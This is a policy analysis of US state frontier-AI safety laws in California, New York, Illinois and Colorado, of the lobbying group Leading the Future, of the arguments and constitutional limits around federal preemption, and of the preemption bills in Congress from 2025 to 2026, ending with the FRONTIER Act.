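The group's support for the New York act suggests that it could accept SB 53. The two laws cover the same models, and California allows more time to report and sets lower fines for repeated violations, so the group would have trouble explaining why it accepts New York's rules but rejects California's. But this is an inference. The group may have accepted New York's act only because California's law already existed and the extra burden was small, in which case it might still have preferred that neither state had legislated.

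California's SB 53 requires AI developers to write safety plans. Andreessen Horowitz, a donor to Leading the Future, wants Congress to preempt state rules of this kind, which suggests that the group does too.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois followed the California model and added a requirement that neither of the other two states has. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, after the Illinois House passed it unanimously (Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The most extensive duties again fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must manage risks under a written framework, publish reports on new models and tell the state about incidents (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

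They must also hire an independent third party every year to check whether they are complying. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond California and New York. New York's act requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors. Illinois's yearly checks make it considerably harder for a company to ignore the framework it wrote for itself.

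The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Congress could therefore preempt the audit requirement before any developer has had to undergo an audit.

Lawyers disagree about whether the California, New York and Illinois laws form a patchwork. Levi and colleagues say that Illinois adds to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and considers them a de facto national compliance standard, because a company that sells its models in these states sells them everywhere. Both descriptions are fair. The duties overlap heavily, and a developer will probably write one framework for all three states. The auditor it hires for Illinois will then check the same document it publishes in California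 and New York, so the strictest state effectively sets the national rule on audits. Companies now have less reason to object to separate rulebooks than they would have had in 2025, but more reason to object to audits.

Leading the Future has no known position on SB 315, even though Illinois was another of its first four states. OpenAI endorsed the law, according to Crowell. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's top strategist calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", and contrasts this with the company president's funding of a super PAC that is trying to preempt the states. OpenAI's endorsement does not commit Leading the Future to anything, but it may help explain the group's silence. Had the group opposed SB 315, it would have been fighting a bill that had almost unanimous support in the legislature and the public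 backing of a company led by one of the group's largest donors.

Other parts of the industry did object. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies that is not part of the Leading the Future network, asked Pritzker on June 2 to veto the bill or strike one subsection. Its letter, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* (Bos, 2026), disputed the claim that the bill was aligned with California and New York law. An opponent of SB 315 could therefore have made the uniformity argument against it, but Leading the Future apparently did not do so in public.

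### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, instead covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or rent them a home. To prevent discrimination, businesses using "high-risk" systems would have had to run risk-management programs and assess the systems' effects in advance. A violation would have counted as an unfair trade practice, with civil penalties of up to $20,000. The act applied regardless of a model's size, so a bank that bought a small scoring program could have had duties under it, while a developer training a very large model that nobody used for such decisions might have had none.

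The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Lawmakers moved its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. They then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to worries about overregulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's push for preemption and the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act. A bipartisan committee of legislators recommended the changes.

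The new law drops the impact assessments and focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026)). It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer. If a landlord's screening software helped to reject a rental applicant, the applicant would have rights to information and review, but the landlord would not have had to assess the software's risks beforehand. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

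Leading the Future has no known position on either version of Colorado's AI law. The replacement requires less of companies than the 2024 act, but lawmakers did not model it on the frontier laws in California and New York. A group that mainly wanted less regulation would therefore have had more reason to praise it than one that mainly wanted uniform rules, which makes Colorado a better test of the group's priorities than New York. The nonprofit's praise for Colorado in August 2026 concerned only data centers.

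The donor evidence is also less clear on Colorado's new law. The law mostly covers how businesses use automated tools, so some of it might remain in force under Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap, depending on how Congress distinguished developing a model from using one.

### Ohio, and the state politicians the group supports

Ohio was the other state named in the launch release. Unlike California, New York and Illinois, it had not passed a frontier safety law by July 2026, so the group had no enacted law like the RAISE Act to oppose there.

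*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the group had endorsed 18 state legislative candidates, all Republicans, in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. None was in the four states the group had named at its launch. Moffatt explained the endorsements in April by saying that states "play a critical role in getting this right". That sounds like acceptance of state AI policy, though a group that wants lighter state rules also has good reason to elect friendly state legislators.

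Leading the Future evidently does not require every candidate it supports to reject state AI laws. It has pledged money to Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Jenkins reports that Donalds has signaled support for Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights, which failed to pass in 2026, and cites Politico's reporting that Donalds apparently opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. Public First Action, Leading the Future's main rival, has run advertisements supporting him for that reason. Leading the Future may have backed Donalds because he was the front-runner and it wanted his goodwill.

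### Does the group oppose all state AI laws?

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes AI super PACs, led by Leading the Future, as trying to block state-by-state rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. This is an inference from the groups' spending and demands, and it fits the November 2025 campaign to override state laws better than it fits the group's treatment of the RAISE Act. The group attacked the bill, but Vlasto later cited the final act as proof of good faith instead of continuing the attack.

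Little besides the New York example supports the alternative, that the group accepts state laws as long as they match. By August 2026, three large states had adopted frontier laws that cover much the same companies and share most of their requirements. Hunt, the group's spokesman, nonetheless told Jenkins that month that AI policy belongs at the federal level. He said that protecting people while fostering innovation was "very difficult" to do "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion". If matching state laws were enough for the group, he would probably have said so then, perhaps with a complaint about the Illinois audits.

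New York's final act partly addresses the problem of duplicate rules. The state may let a developer meet its incident-reporting requirement by following a federal one that is about as strict or stricter. The developer would then send New York a copy of its federal report instead of preparing a separate one. Congress could remove much of the duplication in reporting this way without preempting any state law, but only by passing a rule strict enough to qualify. Leading the Future has not publicly proposed extending this arrangement to other duties or other states.

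The group seems willing to tolerate a state law that requires little more of large developers than they already do, but it still wants Congress to take over AI regulation. This narrower reading fits the evidence better than either of the previous two. Similarity to other states' laws probably makes a law easier for the group to accept, but the only evidence that similarity is enough is one statute and a reporter's paraphrase of one interview.

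If California and New York adopted Illinois's annual audits, their laws would become stricter and the three states' laws would match more closely. Leading the Future's response to that change would be more revealing, because a group concerned chiefly with uniformity could accept it, but one concerned chiefly with the burden on developers would oppose it.

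## The arguments for and against a single national rule

Leading the Future's leaders talk about patchworks, innovation and China, which is a short version of an argument that business groups have made more fully. These groups argue that AI products cross state lines, so differing state rules raise the cost of making and using them. They say that small firms bear the worst of that cost and that the delay helps China, so Congress should set one rule. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

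### AI products cross state lines

Hardly anyone disputes that the strictest large state can end up setting the rule everywhere, as with Illinois's audits. A developer usually releases one version of a model for the whole country, and data crosses state borders, as Bradley (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, points out. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and few developers could afford to stay out of all three. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object that legislators in those states and Colorado are imposing their will on everyone else. That objection would hold even if the rules were cheap to follow, because people in other states can't vote for those legislators.

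But many state AI laws concern events within one state. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists laws that Newsom signed on September 30. One bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline a worker, and another requires public comments at local government meetings to come from real people. An employer in Fresno can obey the employment law without changing the model it uses. So the fact that AI crosses state borders is a better reason for a single national rule on building models than for one on using them. Andreessen Horowitz made roughly the same distinction in its roadmap. State legislators apply similar reasoning within their own states. The California and Illinois frontier laws both preempt local AI rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

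### Differing rules raise costs

Advocates of preemption usually begin with the number of state bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, puts the 2026 figure above 1,500, in 45 states. David Sacks has cited 1,200 bills as proof that fifty states are "going in fifty different directions".

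Most of these bills never become law. Hayden (2026) makes this point in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, using MultiState's 2025 figures, which appear in the first three rows below.

| State AI measures in 2025 | Number | Share of bills introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 1,136 | 100% |
| Bills that became law | 136 | 12% |
| Laws that directly regulate AI companies | 26 | 2% |
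| Laws with broad safety duties for frontier developers | 2 | 0.2% |

The two laws in the last row are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December, after MultiState had published its count. Illinois added a third in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that Connecticut adopted one part of the model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. In October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, still listed only California, New York and Illinois. At most four state laws, then, specifically bind frontier developers.

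Other trackers give different totals, probably because they define an AI law differently and stop counting on different dates. Brennen's center at New York University counted 159 AI laws for all of 2025. By July 1, 2026, it had counted 109 for the year in 29 states, down from 121 in 39 states at the same point in 2025. The final 2026 total will be higher because California signed its AI laws in September. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025. That is about half the number of bills usually cited. Much of the rest concerns government itself. Of the 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 that Hayden read, 43 dealt with budgets, including $3.5 million for AI research at the University of North Carolina. Only 33, in 12 states, had rules specific to companies that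 develop or deploy AI.

Even a few state laws could be expensive to follow if they conflicted. Frontier developers have a weak case for this complaint. Dunne, a researcher at George Washington University, writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) that the three state laws that cover them form what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Chatbot companies have a stronger case. Brennen counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, eight in Republican-run states and six in Democratic-run ones. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human, but the parties disagree about age checks and parental supervision, so a company with users nationwide may need to build different sign-up procedures.

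### What the cost estimates measure

Several groups have tried to estimate the cost of state rules. Writing for the US Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) give national figures using the method of a Colorado study by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that promotes free enterprise. The James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market group, modeled costs in Florida. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, estimates the value of preemption itself in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). California's government commissioned economists to estimate the cost of its privacy agency's rules, and Rinehart (2025) reviews their work in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*.

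| Who produced it | What it covers | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Institute | Colorado's 2024 act | Production costs rise 1% in six industries | About 40,000 Colorado jobs in 2030 |
| Crenshaw and Richards | Colorado's rules applied nationwide | Productivity falls 1% | Up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 |
| James Madison Institute | Limits on AI use in Florida | Workers lose productivity when rules limit AI | $38 billion and 54,000 jobs a year |
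| CCIA | Preemption of state AI laws | AI's forecast growth depends on preemption | $600 billion for the federal budget through 2035 |
| Economists for California | State rules on risk assessments and automated decisions | Hours of work multiplied by wages | About $1 billion in the first year |

The Chamber's figure is the most useful to advocates, but it has a basic problem. The Common Sense Institute chose a 1% cost increase to illustrate what "even a minimal cost burden" would do. Crenshaw and Richards write that the institute "projects" a 1% loss of productivity, which makes an assumption sound like a finding. Their model also applies Colorado's requirements to the entire country, so it estimates the cost of strict rules that are the same for every business. A single federal law copied from Colorado's would produce the same losses, so the figure supports lighter regulation, with or without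 preemption.

CCIA's $600 billion estimate depends even more on its premise. Of that total, $561 billion is extra tax revenue, which CCIA calculated by taking a forecast that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and attributing all of that growth to preemption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if state laws remained in place. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the growth, the revenue would be about $56 billion. The Florida estimate equals nearly 2% of the state's output, while the national loss the Chamber estimates is about 0.15% of the GDP projected for 2030. The rules in the two models differ, but a gap that wide mostly reflects what each group assumed about productivity.

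California's economists, working from actual tasks, estimated that a first risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768, and that changes to automated decision systems would cost a business between $21,874 and $32,810. Rinehart calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and suspects that these are too low, partly because small firms would have to hire outside specialists. To check them, he asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers. Two estimated that the risk assessment would take 400 to 580 hours, but their estimates are hardly better evidence than the economists'.

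The closest estimate of compliance costs for frontier developers comes from a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed. Federal officials expected it to take up to 15 companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups thought that was far too low, and one executive suggested the cost could reach $815,500 per company. Even that would be only 0.16% of $500 million, the revenue above which the heavier state duties apply. Illinois's audits would add to the cost, but expenses on this scale seem unlikely to slow a company of that size.

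None of these figures isolates the cost of differences between state laws. A business that has written a risk assessment for California can probably reuse much of it in Colorado, and the case for uniformity depends on the cost of the remaining work. A trade group for small app developers, which opposes the patchwork of state laws, told S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

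### Small firms bear more of the cost

This reasoning is sound because much compliance work costs about the same whatever a company's size. By California's figures, a risk assessment and an automated decision system together would cost a business roughly $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year. That is 0.6% to 0.8% of sales for a company that sells $5 million a year, and less than a thousandth of a percent for one that sells $5 billion. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that the largest companies have compliance departments bigger than entire startups. This step in the argument also matters to Leading the Future's main donor, a venture capital firm that makes its money from young companies.

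The survey evidence is weaker. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI rules, and that a third would scale back their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's. But many of the owners were predicting how they would respond to laws they had never had to follow. The Chamber's other figure, a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for a small California business, covers privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as rules on automated decisions.

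Legislators can also protect small firms without preemption by exempting them, as the frontier laws do with their revenue threshold. Colorado's 2024 act had a carve-out for small businesses that use AI systems, but Alston & Bird (2026) point out that the lighter 2026 replacement has none. A small Colorado landlord who screens tenants with software will not be exempt, but will have fewer duties than the old act gave large companies.

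### Delay helps China

Bradley cites reports that China is showing signs of taking the lead in AI, and the Fortune piece contrasts America's differing state rules with China's single national framework. It also acknowledges that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation". If China is gaining under strict but uniform rules, that supports having a single American rule but not making it weak.

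The bigger weakness is the lack of evidence that state laws slow development. Neither Bradley nor Crenshaw and Richards name a model that a state law delayed. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027, so they have had little chance to delay anything. Federal officials, by contrast, have recently restricted or held back the release of leading models on national security grounds, according to Brennen, so a national regulator can slow American developers too.

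### Whether one federal rule follows

If every step were true, the argument would justify a single national rule but not show how strict it should be, because a strict federal ceiling would end the differences between states as completely as a weak one.

Bradley was defending a pause on state AI laws, which he called a "national learning period", while Congress wrote its rules. The pause would immediately remove differences between states. It might also remove companies' main reason to want a federal law, because they would already have relief from the states. Bradley answers that Congress can act when it has to, and points to the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on exploitative deepfake images. That law deals with one kind of abuse, and Congress would find it far harder to agree on a general framework for AI.

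### The case for state laws

Defenders of state laws point to Congress's failure to act. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that when Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. On this view, state laws substitute for a federal one, and preempting them before Congress passes it leaves people without either.

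Demand Progress and more than 100 other groups (2025), in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, made that point against the ten-year moratorium, which they called a "total immunity provision". The Chamber replies that much law would remain. Bradley wrote that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish unfair and deceptive practices, and that state attorneys general could still enforce privacy, discrimination and consumer protection laws that applied to all technologies. "Total immunity" is therefore an exaggeration, since landlords who turn away tenants because of their race break the law whether or not they use software to do it.

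The groups reply, persuasively, that general laws are hard to enforce when nobody can see how a system works. A rejected tenant may not know that software scored the application, let alone how it scored other people. A court can order a landlord to hand over records, but only after someone has enough reason to sue. Rules on notice and record-keeping, like those in Colorado's new law, give people that reason. General laws also apply mostly after harm has occurred, whereas the frontier laws require plans and reports meant to prevent it.

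How much a state would lose depends on the statute. Hayden finds that many state AI laws only confirm that existing prohibitions cover AI, and repealing those would change little. Others create new duties. Some make developers liable if they have no safeguards to keep companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and Utah and California bar companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. An exception for general laws might not protect any of these.

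The remaining argument is that states can try out rules and fix them sooner than Congress could. Hung calls this one of federalism's lasting advantages. Colorado's replacement of its 2024 act is the obvious example, but legislators had already failed to rewrite the act in a 2025 special session, and they replaced it under pressure. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), xAI sued, the Justice Department joined on its side, and a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act on April 27, 2026. Lawmakers introduced the replacement four days later. Governor Polis had wanted changes since 2024, so the lawsuit was not the only cause. Still, the act never operated, so no one could learn from it whether its rules worked.

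Critics reply that bad experiments spread. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that in a digital economy a state's experiment can disrupt business far beyond its borders. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* gives an example from California, which in 2025 required large platforms to label AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix the law before it took effect, but by then the idea had reached New York, Florida and Virginia. This is a serious objection to the idea of states as careful laboratories, because legislators were copying a rule before anyone had results. It is a weaker argument for preemption, because a mistake in a federal ceiling would reach all fifty states at once, and only Congress could correct it.

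### What the Constitution allows

Two constitutional rules limit what each side can do. The anti-commandeering rule bars Congress from giving orders to state governments. The Supreme Court derives it from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress could not make local law enforcement officers run background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or forbid it to pass one.

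Congress therefore could not order Colorado to repeal its AI law, or make Illinois's emergency agency collect incident reports for the federal government. Congress can avoid this limit by writing a preemption clause as a right for developers, much as the Court read the airline act.

The limit on the states comes from the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from it that states may not unduly burden that trade even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. They usually uphold laws that treat both alike, unless the burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

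The closest precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let stand California's ban on the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and producers argued that California was regulating farms across the country. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. California's SB 53 likewise applies to developers wherever they have their headquarters. A company could still argue that the law's burden is excessive, and the justices disagreed about how to weigh such burdens, but *Ross* makes that case hard to win.

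Companies can challenge state AI laws under other parts of the Constitution. xAI's suit against Colorado invoked free speech and equal protection, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supports state regulation. In November 2026 EPIC also argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That is right about a president acting alone but too broad about agencies, whose regulations can preempt state law where Congress has given them the authority.

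### Where the two sides meet

Both sides say they want Congress to legislate. Crenshaw and Richards write that the answer "isn't to abandon oversight", and AEI's report calls mandatory transparency, the core of the three frontier laws, "the right starting point". On the other side, Hayden disputes the claim that state laws form a patchwork but accepts preemption if Congress tailors it narrowly and lets states adopt stronger protections for children and consumers.

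Brad Carson of Public First Action would accept preemption under a comprehensive federal law. That position is close to Hayden's, though how close depends largely on what Carson would count as comprehensive. CNBC also found that his group and Leading the Future both favor some guardrails and agree that children need protection online.

Representative Ted Lieu of California, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that there is "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". He cited many Democrats' recent support for a children's online safety bill as a sign that they will accept national standards. But that bill let states go beyond its federal privacy standard, so support for it does not show that those Democrats would vote to block stricter state laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws is "going to be the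 foundation of anything we do". A draft House bill is an attempt to satisfy both men by pairing duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws about model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

New York, California and Illinois all have provisions for accepting an equivalent federal standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires independent audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. If Congress passed a transparency law without audits, developers would still have to undergo Illinois's annual audit unless the law also preempted that requirement.

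## Preemption bills in Congress, 2025 to 2026

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times since May 2025 but has not yet done so. The earliest clause would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all of their AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. By July 2026, the leading House bill would have displaced state law on only three subjects and let the Secretary of Commerce halt a dangerous model. In November, two proposals would instead have let states keep laws stronger than the federal rules.

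### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium in their 2025 budget bill because a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Republicans could therefore have preempted state AI laws without any Democratic votes. The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214.

The clause would have covered a landlord's screening software as well as the largest chatbots. It exempted state laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that treated AI like any other technology, and provisions that carried criminal penalties. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, described the clause as preempting all state AI laws that were not generally applicable and replacing them with "essentially nothing".

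The House vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on a large package of tax and spending changes that included it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had.

Senate reconciliation rules require every provision to affect the federal budget, and a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition that would require states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money. Strictly speaking, this was no longer preemption, since a state could refuse the money and keep its laws.

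Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected to the moratorium because her state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers' likenesses. She then withdrew her support and proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

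That vote, which opponents of preemption often cite, overstates their strength. Cruz voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed, and he and Blackburn both later drafted other bills that would override state AI laws. The vote does show that almost no senator would defend a moratorium without federal rules when voting on it separately.

Leading the Future launched eight weeks after the defeat. The loss may well have persuaded its backers that they needed allies in Congress, although the group did not mention the defeat in its launch release.

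### The defense bill

Republicans tried again that autumn with the defense authorization bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress has passed it every year for more than six decades. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that they were circulating language to preempt enforcement of state AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort, and President Trump supported it.

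The two chambers never agreed on a text, so how long the ban would have lasted and what it would have exempted are unknown. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for the provision and said Republicans would look for another. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes.

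This attempt coincided more closely with Leading the Future's own advertising than any other in Congress. Build American AI began its $10 million campaign eight days before Scalise gave up, so the group evidently asked Congress to act without waiting to see the federal rules.

The choice of a defense bill also changed the number of votes needed. A defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, so at least seven senators from outside the party had to vote with them. Every preemption bill since then has faced the same requirement, which explains much of what sponsors have been willing to offer.

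### Two opposing bills in March 2026

In March 2026, Blackburn, who had removed the moratorium, proposed preemption with federal rules attached in a draft called the Trump America AI Act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the draft would limit state regulation of AI development, preserve some state powers over consumer protection, and set a national standard.

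On the same day, House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act (Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards Act) to defend the states' right to regulate AI. Neither bill was likely to win much support from the other party. A Republican and a Democrat worked together on the House proposals that followed.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Two more members from each party joined them. Obernolte had supported the ten-year moratorium, according to the Institute for Law & AI, while Trahan had long wanted more oversight of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts the draft at 269 pages, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes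 Federal* lists AI literacy, the workforce, cybersecurity and international standards among the draft's subjects.

The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the clause, which said no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" such a law, so it covered existing laws as well as new ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" meant anything a developer did before deploying the model. Laws on companion chatbots would have survived because they govern what happens after deployment, and so would general laws that are not specific to AI.

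A dividing line based on deployment is awkward to apply. California's SB 53 requires developers to write a safety framework, which they would mostly do before deployment, and to report serious incidents, which may happen months afterward. Read literally, the draft might have preempted the framework requirement but not the reporting requirement.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the result differently, dividing the affected state laws into two groups. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, turning their main duties into national ones. It would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The federal government would write voluntary watermarking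 standards instead.

Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Illinois legislators would lose control of their state's rule either way, but if the rule were federalized, a federal version of the duty would still bind the company, which matters a lot to someone worried about a dangerous model.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had a federal duty to publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, and hire outside auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would also have had to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the federal government, to judge whether their safeguards against catastrophe were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small testing office in the Commerce Department, would have run the system with an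 authorized budget of $100 million a year, up from $15 million. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

IAPP's *A view from DC* judged the proposed regime arguably stronger than existing state frameworks, but noted that it relied on private audits and gave no federal agency the power to block a model's release.

But opposition came quickly. Speaking as president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson, who also heads Leading the Future's main rival, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. The advocacy group had already begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the clause. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported opposition from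 industry and organized labor.

Carson's description fits the three years of preemption, but it omits that the federal requirements went beyond the state ones and that only the preemption was due to expire. Unless Congress renewed the preemption, the federal duties would have stayed in place as a floor and states could have added to them again. Trahan's office presented the deadline as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. An AI company would have had reason to see it as a risk, since the company could have faced new state rules after three years on top of the federal audits.

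Obernolte and Trahan's preemption clause came close to what Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future's largest donor, had asked for in its roadmap. But the firm had offered only basic disclosure in return, much less than the audits, licensed assessors and daily fines that Obernolte and Trahan were asking for.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft in seven weeks. On July 23, 2026, they and the same four colleagues introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The new bill preempts much less state law than the June draft, has no sunset, and adds a power to stop dangerous models.

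#### What developers would owe

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an annual audit of its compliance. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an IVO.

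An auditor could pass a company that had followed a poor safety plan, but an IVO would have to decide whether the plan and the company's safeguards were adequate. The bill defines them as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that supports the bill, compares the audit to checking that a student has completed an essay, and the IVO's work to judging whether the argument holds up. None of the three state frontier laws has an outside body judge whether a company's plan and safeguards are adequate.

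In other respects, the July bill requires less. The June draft would have required an IVO for every frontier developer with $500 million in annual revenue. A company that earned $1 billion a year and spent $2 billion a year on AI would have needed an IVO under the June draft but would need only the annual audit under the July bill.

The FRONTIER Act's duty to report stolen models is stricter than New York's because the act counts any unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody has been hurt.

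The largest new power would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if it was still in training or used only internally by its developer. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. A company that defied an order could pay $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

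This resembles the ban on risky releases in New York's 2025 bill, which Leading the Future attacked, but the threshold is higher because the danger must be imminent. The section also limits the government, since no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other route.

#### What states would lose

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and reporting of safety incidents. States could still pass general laws, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies' purchases.

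The table below applies the texts to several kinds of state law. Some entries are interpretations that a court could reject.

| State law | Ten-year moratorium | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Unenforceable | Largely displaced | Largely displaced, with some doubt about existing laws |
| California's training data summaries | Unenforceable | Displaced | Probably stands |
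| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Unenforceable | Mostly stands | Stands |
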